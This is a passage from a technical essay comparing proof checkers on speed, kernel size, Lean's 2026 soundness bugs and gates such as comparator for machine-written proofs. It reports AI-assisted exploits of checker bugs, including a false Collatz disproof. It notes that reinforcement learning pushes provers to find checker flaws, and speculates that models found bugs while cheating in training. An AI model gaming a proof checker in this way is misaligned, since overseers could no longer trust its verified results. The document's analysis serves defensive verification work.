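A smaller file can also be slower to check. Blanqui's Lambdapi files total 1.1 GB, compared with 1.3 GB for the Dedukti file, partly because they omit types that Lambdapi can infer. Lambdapi took 51 minutes to check its files with 16 parallel jobs, while Dedukti's checker took 4 minutes 11 seconds. Inferring the missing types may explain some of the extra time, but Lambdapi is a full proof assistant and may be slower for other reasons.

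### Five systems in one table

No published experiment has run all five systems on the same theorems and machine, so the table combines the closest available measurements. It lists a library's size only where that is the size of the files the tool read.

| System | Kept after proving | What the tool checked | Tool, date and machine | Kind of timing | Time | MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
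| Metamath | every step | set.mm, 34 MB | O'Rear's verifier, 2019, 3.9 GHz Intel i7 | stored proofs, one thread | 0.93 s | 37 |
| HOL Light | theorems only | base library, 2,834 named theorems | HOL Light, 2024, i9-13950HX | replay | 1 min 14 s | none |
| HOL Light, translated | recorded steps | base library, 1.3 GB | Dedukti's checker, 2024, i9-13950HX | translated proofs | 4 min 11 s | 5.2 |
| Isabelle | theorems, with proof terms on request | 10,000 lines of HOL | Nipkow and Roßkopf's checker, 2021, i7-9750H | whole Isabelle run, about 90% of it checking | 26 min | none |
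| Isabelle, translated | recorded steps | HOL up to lists, 2.5 GB | Kontroli, 2022, 2.2 GHz Haswell | translated proofs, one thread | 5 min 6 s | 8.2 |
| Coq | proof terms without calculations | standard library | Coq development version, May 2026, processor not given | build with tactics, processor time | 7 min 17 s | none |
| HOL Light, in Coq | recorded steps | base library, 1.1 GB | Coq, 2024, i9-13950HX | translated proofs, elapsed time with 16 jobs | 31 min 35 s | 0.6 |
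| Lean | proof terms without calculations | Mathlib, 5.9 GB | official checker 4.35.0, November 2026 | export, time from instruction counts | 33.7 min | 2.9 |
| Lean | proof terms without calculations | Mathlib, 5.9 GB | nano-lean 0.4.4, November 2026 | export, time from instruction counts | 63.0 s | 94 |

Both Mathlib times use Lean Kernel Arena's fixed conversion rate. Nipkow and Roßkopf ran their checker on proof terms taken directly from Isabelle's memory, so there is no file size to divide by the time.

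Carneiro also mentions a run in which O'Rear's verifier checked set.mm in 0.7 seconds on a two-core 1.6 GHz Intel processor. That run probably used an earlier, smaller file than the 34 MB version, because he describes set.mm there as having over 23,000 proofs, while the 34 MB version had over 34,000. Dividing 34 MB by 0.7 seconds would then give too high a speed, about 49 MB per second. The table uses the run with a known file size.

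### Why bytes are not equal units

Nano-lean processes more than twice as many bytes per second as O'Rear's verifier, but it doesn't necessarily check proofs faster. A single letter in a compressed Metamath proof can apply a theorem, while a line of the Mathlib export averages about 53 bytes and usually describes one small part of an expression. The proof of "P implies P" takes 28 letters and a list of four labels in set.mm. Its simplified Lean export has eight entries, or more than 400 bytes at the average length. Set.mm also contains explanatory comments, which a verifier can skip in almost no time.

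Checking time per byte can vary even within one format. Lean Kernel Arena has an 18.1 MB export called reachability, which the official checker takes 23.5 seconds to check. That is about 0.8 MB per second, less than a third of its rate on Mathlib. Nano-lean checks the same file at about 10 MB per second, roughly a ninth of its rate on Mathlib. Both are probably slower on this file because of calculations it leaves to the checker.

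Size predicts checking time better when the proofs list their steps and come from the same translator. In *ProofCloud*, Dedukti's checker processes the four largest OpenTheory packages at 436 to 495 KB of compressed data per second, although they cover different subjects. Doubling the size of one of these packages would probably roughly double its checking time.

### Where Metamath's lead comes from

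The official Lean checker takes about 3,500 times as long on Mathlib as metamath-knife took on set.mm in October 2025. Library size, the choice of program and time per theorem each account for part of the difference. The following calculation uses 270,000 theorems for Mathlib and 47,000 for set.mm.

| Part of the gap | Factor | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib has more theorems | 5.7 | 270,000 ÷ 47,000 |
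| The official checker is slower than nano-lean | 32 | 33.7 min ÷ 63.0 s |
| Nano-lean takes longer per theorem than metamath-knife | 19 | 0.23 ms ÷ 0.012 ms |
| All three together | about 3,500 | 5.7 × 32 × 19 |

The factor of 32 is the most reliable, because both programs checked the same file and the arena counted their instructions in the same way. Lean's logic and the export format don't contribute to it. The total gap also depends on the Metamath verifier. Metamath.exe took 3.3 seconds in the same tests as metamath-knife, which would reduce the gap between the two systems' standard programs to a factor of about 600. Between their fastest programs, the factor is about 110, or 19 per theorem.

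This last factor of 19 closely matches the difference in file size per theorem. The Mathlib export is about 22 KB per theorem, roughly 20 times as large as set.mm at about 1.1 KB. Since metamath-knife and nano-lean both process roughly 90 MB per second, nearly all of Metamath's remaining lead comes from having fewer bytes to read and check per theorem.

Some of those extra bytes come from a wordy encoding of the proofs. Ullrich's compressed Mathlib files took up 200 MB in January 2024, only four to six times the size of the uncompressed set.mm, although Mathlib has several times as many theorems. The comparison favours Lean because set.mm would shrink under compression too, but it still suggests that a more compact export could remove much of the difference in size. Checking time wouldn't necessarily fall by the same factor, since the checker must still go through the expressions the file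 describes.

Metamath Zero gives independent evidence that the format matters. Its new format and program together were almost five times as fast as O'Rear's verifier on nearly the same mathematics, although both files stored every step.

A typical Mathlib theorem may prove more than a typical set.mm theorem, which would explain part of the factor of 19. Mathlib's export also includes definitions and parts of Lean's own libraries, but the calculation divides the total by the number of theorems alone. Set.mm also benefits from contributors who spend time looking for shorter proofs. These measurements therefore can't separate the effects of logic, format and content on the factor of 19.

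Leaving calculations to the kernel seems to explain little of the gap on ordinary proofs. If equality tests took most of nano-lean's time, its speed per byte would probably vary more across the large Lean libraries than it does. These calculations matter much more for unusual files such as reachability.

Storing every proof step doesn't by itself make checking fast. Dedukti took more than three times as long to check the recorded proofs of HOL Light's base library as HOL Light took to replay the scripts. In Carneiro's comparison, however, checking the stored Metamath proofs was far faster than replaying HOL Light's scripts. The Metamath proofs are short and already in the verifier's format, while the HOL Light proofs translated for Dedukti contain millions of small steps.

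## Kernel size, soundness bugs and second checkers

Nano-lean checks Mathlib 32 times as fast as Lean's official checker, but that speed is no use to a gate if nano-lean accepts false proofs. The usual advice is to make a prover's correctness depend on only a small amount of code. John Harrison argues in his *hol light* slides that this makes a prover dramatically more reliable. In the summer of 2026, people used AI models to find a series of soundness bugs in Lean, whose kernel does far more than HOL Light's.

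### How much code has to be right

The counts below are source lines in the code that decides whether a proof step is valid. Different people made the counts and may have treated comments and blank lines differently.

| System | Code counted | Lines | Left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | a whole verifier, with its parser | about 300, Python | the axioms, checks on definitions, Python itself |
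| HOL Light | kernel | 400 to 500, OCaml | the three axioms, the OCaml compiler |
| Isabelle | code for the theorem type | about 2,500, Standard ML | the rest of the kernel, the compiler |
| Coq | kernel, in 2021 | about 20,000, OCaml | the virtual machine's C code, the OCaml compiler |

Bansal and colleagues gave the lower figure for HOL Light. A commenter on Hacker News says HOL Light's kernel is a single file of about 500 lines, while Lean's fills a directory of C++ files.

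Part of the difference comes from where each system puts its axioms. A Metamath verifier has no built-in set theory. The axioms of set theory are in set.mm, where a person has to read them. HOL Light uses an axiom to get an infinite collection of objects. Coq and Lean define the natural numbers using general rules for defining new types, which are implemented in the kernel.

None of the counts includes the software that the kernels depend on. Lean's kernel uses the GMP library for arithmetic on large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have errors that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases, according to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026). Lean's portable Linux releases used GMP 6.1.2 until Lean 4.33.1 came out in August 2026.

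Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a very short proof of the theorem as checked. The proof exploits an error in the function that extracts part of a text string. This function is outside the kernel, so a count of the kernel's lines would not include it. The company found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code. In version 4.34.0, Lean's developers corrected two faults in the function: a memory error and a mismatch between the compiled code and the function's logical definition.

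### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance and with no steps missing. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, which no sound system can prove. Every other statement follows from False, so the same trick could also have "proved" the conjecture. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

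Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean in 2013, explained the error in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The error concerned inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for instance, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside an existing one. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees, so the definition of Tree mentions List Tree.

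Lean's kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type, here a special kind of list for trees. Some types have a phantom parameter, an input that isn't used in building their members. The kernel left phantom parameters out of the auxiliary type, so it never checked the expressions supplied for them. Ordinary Lean source can't trigger this bug because the elaborator checks those expressions first, but a program that passes definitions straight to the kernel can. Using comparator, Lean's tool for hostile proofs, did not prevent this, according to the notes published with the fix (Lean, 2026).

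Nanoda did check the phantom parameter, but it had an unrelated bug: it didn't verify the type name when a proof took a field out of a structure. The false proof passed both checkers because the part that Lean's kernel never inspected contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the corrected version came out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the timing reflects the arrival of models strong enough to find such bugs.

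Kumar also had a reason to want attention. He co-develops Candle, the verified version of HOL Light. A comment under *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle. The comment adds that everyone who reviewed the proof could detect the cheat, as could the AI model Claude.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. His argument is strongest for accidental errors. If two unrelated checkers each wrongly accept one accidental error in a thousand, both will accept about one in a million. But someone who is looking for bugs can find one in each checker separately and combine them, as in the Collatz proof, so a second checker may do little more than double that person's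 work.

### Paulson's question

Lawrence Paulson drew a different lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the Machine Logic blog, where he asked why Lean's kernel has to handle inductive types and recursive functions at all. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and could find a monstrous new one tomorrow.

Isabelle/HOL supports inductive datatypes without adding anything to its kernel. Berghofer and Wenzel's *Inductive datatypes in HOL* describes a package that accepts types defined in terms of each other, nested types and types whose members branch infinitely. The package builds each new type from existing ones by ordinary definitions, then proves the induction principle as a theorem. If the package has a bug, one of its proofs fails. Lean's kernel generates the induction principle itself, so a similar bug there can produce a false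 theorem.

Paulson calls the Isabelle way "hard toil", according to the Hacker News discussion of his post. Readers there also quote him as arguing that only systems that keep proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel.

De Moura answers that the bug was a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's developers promise more hardening, tests and independent kernels. This doesn't quite answer Paulson's objection that the program had to be complicated enough to contain the mistake.

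Some Hacker News commenters give better reasons for Lean's design. Anyone who stores proofs must keep them from becoming enormous, and letting the kernel compute does that effectively. Users of Coq and Lean also want their definitions to run as programs. Another commenter disputes the second reason because Isabelle can export definitions as programs without any proof objects.

Convenience also matters. In a December 2021 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Carneiro called nested inductive types the biggest addition to Lean 4's kernel since his thesis on Lean's theory. One participant said the trouble with types that only imitate inductive ones is that users expect them to behave like the real thing, so every tactic has to help with "upholding the fiction".

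Paulson's argument explains the Collatz bug well, since the faulty code was the kind that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel. The link he draws to proof objects is weaker, because Metamath stores every step of every proof and its verifier is still the smallest in the table. Set.mm builds recursive functions from a definition, df-rdg, much as Isabelle does. Leaving computations and type constructions out of the proof seems to enlarge a kernel. Metamath includes them, so its users have to write more steps.

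Lean could also move part of the way towards Isabelle. A proposal in the Zulip Chat Archive would let users replace an inductive type with plain definitions that behave identically. For example, the natural numbers could become lists whose entries are all the same, with the list of length 3 standing for 3. The kernel would then only have to check the replacement, and the construction of nested types could move outside the kernel.

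Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler forms as a further check, without changing the kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* presents it as a step towards checking such translations with a verified kernel for a simpler logic.

### Eight faults in a month

The Collatz bug was one of several. Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Comparator's users were safe because a hostile program could exploit the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a false theorem accepted.

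Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August, and its notes list twelve changes to the kernel (Lean, 2026). Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of the five bugs, the Collatz bug and an error in handling the levels of types, also affected people who relied on comparator with the official kernel alone.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, found with the company's internal models. The fixes came out on 21 August. All three bugs needed deliberately constructed input, according to the release notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from strangers.

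- The kernel saved the results of successful equality tests and combined them. If it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal, even where its own test would have failed to show this. Its answers therefore depended on the order of earlier questions, and an OpenAI agent turned this into two different false proofs.
- The kernel has to know whether a type is a statement, because it restricts what a program may take out of a proof. When it couldn't tell, it answered no instead of rejecting the expression, and so skipped the restriction.
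- Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can clear the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits and could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the resulting corruption could lead to a proof of False.

That makes eight soundness bugs fixed between 22 July and 21 August, at least five of which people found with AI models. Coq, by comparison, has had about one critical bug a year.

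These numbers depend as much on how hard people have looked for bugs as on the software itself. In a discussion that RebelPotato started, an anonymous commenter reports finding soundness bugs in "a couple major verifiers" for Metamath, even though they are simple, and blames the small number of people who read the code. HOL Light also has a small kernel, but Bernstein (2026) describes it as having survived particularly intense audits, so we can't tell from its good record how much the small kernel helped.

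The repairs also made Lean's kernel larger, but added kernel code can make a system safer if it only rejects things. The kernel now checks the induction principles it generates and limits the numbers it computes to 128 MB, partly to keep GMP within a range where it has been used heavily.

### What the other checkers caught

Lean's developers recorded how two other checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, fared on some of these faults.

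| Fault in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter | free of it, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz proof through another bug | shared it |
| Combined equality results | rejected both false proofs | not reported |
| Failure to recognise a statement | accepted the false proof | believed free of it |
| Overflowing reference counter | unaffected | written in Lean, so it uses the same runtime |

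Every fault in the table, except perhaps the second, escaped or could have escaped at least one program besides the official kernel. No fault is known to have escaped both lean4lean and the current version of nanoda. Lean4lean shared the phantom-parameter bug because Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, and a line-by-line port isn't independent of the original even if it is written in another language.

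As of 28 November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena tested 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Of these checkers, 27 accepted none of the proofs, including nanoda, lean4lean, nano-lean and the official checker. However, 12 of the 27 declined or failed to finish some tests, so only 15 rejected all 97 proofs. The other nine checkers accepted between one and six each, 29 in total.

Going by the names of the tests, at least 16 of those 29 mistakes involve nested inductive types. Six checkers accept the same invalid proof, though two pairs among them have closely related names, such as metalean-slow and metalean-fast, so the six probably come from fewer than six separate efforts. People who write checkers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult part of the logic, so their programs are less independent than one would expect from their number.

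A perfect score also has limited meaning, because developers can download the tests and correct their programs until they pass. In June 2026, Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* listed that checker as rejecting all 49 invalid proofs then in the tests. The number of invalid proofs has grown quickly since, and many of the additions have names that match the summer's bugs. A checker's record on them doesn't predict how it will handle the next kind of error.

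Requiring several checkers to agree also has a drawback, since one of them may reject a valid proof. Lean4lean rejects seven of the arena's valid tests, including navier-stokes-euler, a 1.5 GB export that the official checker accepts after 11.2 minutes. When checkers used as a gate disagree, it is better for a person to investigate than for the gate to decide automatically.

People can inspect a proof more closely than a checker does. Thomas, a programmer at the Mathlib Initiative and one of the two people behind the wager in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, points out that Lean rejects the Collatz proof's bad definition when it is written back out as ordinary source. An automated version of that test could check every definition in a submission.

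His colleague Max expects AI systems to get past such defences. The two have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and experienced Lean users will then examine it for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. Max says it isn't clear whether OpenAI's models found their bugs because somebody asked them to or while trying to cheat in training.

### A partly verified checker

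A proof that a checker follows the rules of its logic would rule out whole classes of error. Candle has such a proof, and MetaCoq has one for most of Coq's core logic. Carneiro and other volunteers are working on one for lean4lean, but nested inductive types, where the phantom-parameter bug occurred, are among the last areas they have yet to formalise. The bug and the gap in the proof both involve nested types because what makes these types hard to program also makes them hard to reason about.

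The work also needs a precise description of Lean's logic to compare the program with. Thomas would like one that isn't just "whatever the kernel accepts". Writing it could uncover errors, as the proof of completeness did for Coq.

Verifying a checker shifts trust to the prover that checks its correctness proof. Lean checks the proofs about lean4lean, so an error in Lean's kernel could in principle hide an error in lean4lean. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* describes an earlier verified kernel, based on HOL Light's, whose proofs similarly depend on HOL4, an unverified prover. This is a smaller worry than trusting an unverified checker with hostile input, because the people who write a correctness proof aren't trying to exploit the prover, and other programs can recheck the finished proof.

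### Does speed help or hurt?

Running several fast checkers can take less processor time than running the official one. At the arena's conversion rate, nano-lean, gruszka and mathgraph together need about 3.8 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, roughly a ninth of the official checker's 33.7 minutes. Adding nanoda brings the total to just under 20 minutes.

But speed often comes from clever code, and several of the bugs were in such code. The combined equality results avoided repeating tests, and the developers replaced them with a plain store of earlier answers. GMP and the reference counter also exist for efficiency. Isabelle had a similar problem when its kernel began to use several threads. A thread could use a theorem on the promise that another thread would prove it. According to an anecdote on Hacker News, the first version accepted a proof that relied on the same promise it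 was meant to fulfil, which was enough to prove False.

In the arena, fast checkers don't make more mistakes than slow ones. Of the 19 that check Mathlib faster than the official checker, three accept at least one invalid proof, compared with six of the 11 that can't finish Mathlib. Most wrongly accepted proofs therefore seem to come from unfinished programs. The three fastest checkers accept no invalid proofs, although rpylean accepts four.

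The summer's bugs also suggest that second checkers are good at catching errors introduced by optimisation. Nanoda rejected both proofs that exploited the combined equality results, and the overflowing counter didn't affect it. Checkers that don't use GMP would catch GMP's errors. The faults that spread from one checker to another, the phantom parameter and the failure to recognise a statement, were both errors in applying Lean's rules. With so few cases this is only a tendency. A plausible reason is that two programmers seldom invent the same optimisation, but they have to implement the same rules and often consult the official kernel's code while doing so.

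So speed probably helps on balance, provided the checkers really are different. The arena has 30 corner cases where it accepts either answer, because none is known to affect soundness. Nano-lean and gruszka agree on all 30, and on 11 of them they accept what the official checker rejects. They may share code or ideas, or they may both apply Lean's equality rules more permissively. Running both adds less protection than running one of them alongside nanoda or the official checker, which would catch more of the mistakes the two fast programs share.

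## What it costs to gate machine-written proofs in each system

A gate does some work once, when it loads the library it trusts, and some work for every proof it receives. For N submissions, the total cost is:

L + N × (r + b + c + s)

- L is the cost of loading and checking the trusted library.
- r is the cost of receiving a submission.
- b is the cost of rebuilding the proof, if the submission is a script.
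- c is the cost of checking the proof object.
- s is the cost of confirming that the statement and the axioms are the intended ones.

The formula assumes the gate can keep the checked library from one submission to the next. If the gate has to recheck the library each time, L must be added for every submission. With thousands of submissions, rechecking can matter more than the choice of proof system.

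### Who does the work

| System | What the producer does | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath | writes out every step | checks the steps and any new definitions |
| Metamath Zero | writes out every step and unfolding, and builds each expression only once | follows the instructions and compares addresses |
| HOL Light | writes a script that works | reruns the script, searches included |
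| Isabelle | writes a script, after Sledgehammer's long search | reruns the script, with the short searches left in it |
| Coq | writes a script or compiles a .vo file | reruns the script or rechecks the file, and does the calculations |
| Lean | writes a script, or also builds and exports it | checks the export and does the calculations, after building it if only a script arrives |

A gate for machine-written Metamath proofs doesn't have to rebuild the proof, and the files are small. In HOL Light, the gate has to repeat nearly everything the producer did except the failed attempts.

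Checking that a theorem states what was intended takes much the same effort in all of these systems. A program can compare the theorem with a reference copy and list its axioms, but a person has to decide whether the reference copy means what it should. If 10,000 submissions prove 10,000 different statements and each statement takes five minutes to read (an assumed figure), the reading takes 833 hours. If the statement is fixed in advance, a person has to read it only once, however many proofs are submitted. Metamath Zero suits this arrangement well because it keeps statements in a separate file.

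### Running a script and reading an object

Lean, HOL Light and Isabelle scripts can run arbitrary code. Niels Voss pointed out, in a discussion started by Rute (2025, *A better Lean checker*), that a Lean file could carry a virus that makes Lean accept certain false proofs from then on. Guarding against such attacks means running each script in a sandbox, which limits what the script can reach, and checking each submission in a clean copy of the system.

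Checking a finished proof object requires none of this, because the checker only reads it. A Metamath checker could keep set.mm in memory, read a submission, report the result and discard it. A hostile file can still exploit a bug in the checker or use up time and memory, but it has far fewer ways to do damage.

### What Lean's gates check

Rute gives a two-line example of why a successful build isn't enough. The first line makes + mean multiplication on natural numbers. The second proves 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean builds the file, lean4checker accepts it, and Lean's command for listing axioms lists nothing unusual. The kernel has correctly checked a valid proof, but the statement proved is different from the one a reader sees.

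AI systems can find such tricks by accident. Rute describes a case in which a DeepSeek prover used an ordinary tactic, and a bug in Lean kept the theorem from reaching the kernel. Lean4checker alone would not have caught this, because it doesn't check that the file contains the promised theorem. GasStationManager, who wrote the checking tool SafeVerify, adds that reinforcement learning rewards a model for every proof the checker accepts. A model that tries enough things will probably find any flaw in the checker.

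Comparator, Lean's tool for hostile proofs, starts from a trusted file called Challenge, which contains the theorem with a placeholder where the proof should be. The submitter sends a file called Solution, with the same theorem and a proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, it then works as follows:

1. It builds and exports Challenge in a sandbox.
2. It does the same with Solution.
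3. It checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
5. It sends the exported Solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda as well.

Step 3 catches the false addition because the + in Solution leads to a different definition from the + in Challenge. The guarantee also depends on how the gate's owner uses the tool. For example, it holds only if nobody has compiled the submission on the same machine beforehand, since compiling it could have altered the Challenge file.

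Some problems require an answer as well as a proof. For example, a challenge might be to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by giving a statement X and a proof that X is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answers are "true" and "false", but a submitter can let X be the hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so its developers require a further check of such answers, by a person if necessary.

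SafeVerify does less work. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it takes two compiled .olean files, one with the target statements and one with the submission. It runs the contents of both through the kernel, compares names, types and definitions, and checks the axioms. By default it doesn't recheck imported libraries. Compilation happens beforehand, in a sandbox that the gate's owner has to provide.

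Comparator avoids reading .olean files because Lean copies them straight into memory, where a crafted file could attack the checker. It instead reads a text export containing everything the theorem depends on and runs all of it through the kernel for every submission. This extra work adds real protection, since Rute noted in the Lean Kernel Arena discussion thread in January 2026 that James Hanson had recently found exploits that worked against SafeVerify but not against comparator.

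PutnamBench, a set of competition problems, has used SafeVerify for some entries on its public leaderboard, and a marketplace that pays bounties for theorems also uses it. Lean's developers built comparator for a series of AI competitions on Kaggle. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes a program that marks students' work and confirms its verdicts with comparator.

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, offers two levels of proof checking. Its *comparator* describes the second as a "slower, more thorough" version of the standard service. The sample call for the slower service allows a proof 120 seconds and 4 GB of memory. This service supports only Lean 4.21.0, so it may reject a valid proof written for another version.

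Keeping the tools' versions compatible also takes work. In January 2026, a user in the Zulip Chat Archive got an error about an incompatible file header and learned that the export tool must come from the same Lean version as the project. For this reason, one evaluation project on Reservoir pins comparator, the exporter and the sandbox to exact versions.

Producers also have to avoid tactics that hand a long calculation to Lean's compiler and record the result as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference warns that neither lean4checker nor comparator can check such proofs, because they have no access to the compiler. Axiom Math's *verify proof* explains how to permit these axioms by a pattern in their names, but advises against it for untrusted code, since an attacker could choose a name that matches the pattern.

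### Ten thousand submissions

The following example puts numbers into the formula. It relies on four assumptions:

- Each submission has 100 new theorems that build on the system's library.
- Rerunning a script takes 10 seconds of processor time in HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Lean alike, including loading the library from saved files.
- A full Lean export of one submission is 557 MB and takes as long to check as the arena's Std export, which has that size.
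- Receiving files, exporting proofs and comparing statements take no processor time.

The one-time figures are the times measured in earlier sections for set.mm, HOL Light's base library, Isabelle/HOL, Coq's standard library and a build of Mathlib. For checkers that keep the library between submissions, the time per submission is the time for the whole library divided by its number of theorems.

| Gate | Once | Each submission | 10,000 submissions |
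|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, library kept in memory | 0.57 s | 1.2 ms | 13 s |
| Metamath, library rechecked every time | none | 0.57 s | 1.6 h |
| HOL Light, script | 1 min 14 s | 10 s (assumed) | 27.8 h |
| Isabelle, script | 11 min 29 s | 10 s (assumed) | 28.0 h |
| Coq, script | 7 min 17 s | 10 s (assumed) | 27.9 h |
| Lean, script, library trusted as in SafeVerify | 5 h | 10.7 s | 35 h |
| Lean, script, everything rechecked as in comparator | 5 h | 121 s | 341 h |
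| Lean, full export, official checker | none | 111 s | 308 h |
| Lean, full export, nano-lean | none | 6.2 s | 17 h |
| Lean, new theorems only, nano-lean with Mathlib in memory (hypothetical) | 63 s | 23 ms | 5 min |

HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq come out almost equal only because the example uses the same 10 seconds for each. The machines also differ, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

One such gap is within Lean, where rechecking everything takes about ten times as long as trusting the library, with the same proofs and the same kernel. The hypothetical gate in the last row would cut the time from 17 hours to 5 minutes by having nano-lean check Mathlib once and then read only the new theorems. Much of a Lean gate's time therefore goes to checking the same library 10,000 times. Metamath's total also rises, from 13 seconds to 1.6 hours, if the checker restarts for each submission, but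 that is still less time than any real Lean gate in the table takes.

Keeping the library in memory would need new software. Nano-lean would have to read an export that leaves out the library, and the gate would have to check that the export was made against the same version of the library that is in memory. O'Rear's Metamath verifier shows that the idea works. It could recheck set.mm after a small edit in about 18 milliseconds, and at that speed 10,000 submissions would take 3 minutes.

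File sizes differ even more than the times. At set.mm's average size per theorem, the Metamath submissions total 1.1 GB. The full Lean exports total 5.6 TB before compression, while exports of only the new theorems would total about 22 GB.

A small Coq or Lean proof can require a calculation that takes far longer than the average check, so the gate needs a time limit. If 1% of the submissions reach a ten-minute limit (both figures assumed), they take 16.7 hours. That would roughly double the total time for nano-lean with full exports and increase the hypothetical gate's total from 5 minutes to 17 hours. Metamath Zero's bound on running time prevents this if the gate also limits file size.

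### The Navier–Stokes proof

The arena's navier-stokes-euler test is an unusually large real submission. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, in the version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal AI model found the argument and that GPT-6 Astra then wrote and verified the Lean version in 17 hours.

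The evidence linking this proof to the arena's test is the test's name. OpenAI's public repository for the Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, covers both the Navier–Stokes result and a related one on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also have Lean-verified proofs, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) mentions. OpenAI describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's result as one about the Euler equations with an outside force, so the test's name fits OpenAI's repository better.

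The export is 1.5 GB, about a quarter the size of Mathlib's, and presumably includes the large part of Mathlib that the proof uses. On Lean Kernel Arena, 27 of the 36 checkers accept it.

| Checker | Time for navier-stokes-euler |
|---|---|
| nano-lean | 16 s |
| gruszka | 22 s |
| mathgraph | 40 s |
| nanoda | 8.2 min |
| official, version 4.35.0 | 11.2 min |
| tenet | 18.5 min |

Nano-lean checks this file at nearly the same rate as it checks Mathlib. The official checker is slower on this file, at about 2.2 MB per second compared with 2.9 on Mathlib. In these two programs, a proof that an AI system wrote in less than a day therefore takes at most about a third longer to check per megabyte than a library that people wrote over many years. If comparator ran both of its kernels, they alone would take about 19 minutes. Axiom Math's sample limit of 120 seconds would stop the official checker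 long before it finished, but would give nano-lean plenty of time.

The repository includes instructions for checking the results with comparator. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, which holds for the formal statement. People still have to compare that statement with the official description of the prize problem to confirm that they match.

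### The cost of producing the proof

OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes, on the Navier–Stokes problem. These would cost $1.3 million at an assumed price of $10 per million. Eleven minutes of checking on one processor core, at an assumed 5 cents an hour, costs about one cent. Even if the tokens cost a hundredth of that price, no improvement in checking could noticeably change the total.

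Few proofs need so much computing, so a cheaper case is a better test. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, had a language model turn much of James Munkres's general topology textbook into formal proofs. About 130,000 of the resulting 160,000 lines took two weeks and a subscription of about $100, or less than a tenth of a cent per line.

If each of the 10,000 submissions has 1,000 lines (assumed) and costs as much per line as Urban's, producing them costs about $7,700. The most expensive gate in the earlier table uses 341 processor-hours and adds $17, so switching to Metamath could save at most $17. Paying a person $30 an hour (assumed) to read 10,000 different statements would cost $25,000, more than production and checking combined.

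This calculation gives little support to criticism of Lean, at least for finished proofs. Training is harder because it may require a check after every attempt. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, said in the discussion with Rute that replaying the full environment suits the parts of a paper or a high-profile result, but is "not suitable for integration in an AI training loop". If training involved ten million attempts, checking them at 111 seconds each would take 35 years of processor time. That would cost only about $15,000 at 5 cents an hour, but training would also pause for almost two minutes after each attempt unless the model worked on many problems at once.

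Training is also where a weak gate does the most harm, because the model learns from whatever the gate accepts. It may make sense to use a quick check such as SafeVerify's during training and comparator for results that people intend to use. Axiom Math's two services allow the same division.

### AI provers outside Lean

An AI prover needs examples to learn from and tools to work with, and Lean has more of both. According to the June 2026 talk on Lean's website, more than 9,000 GitHub repositories depend on Lean, and an award citation calls it the "de facto choice" for AI systems that reason about mathematics. The talk also describes a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move. Ilya Sergey wrote it in 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

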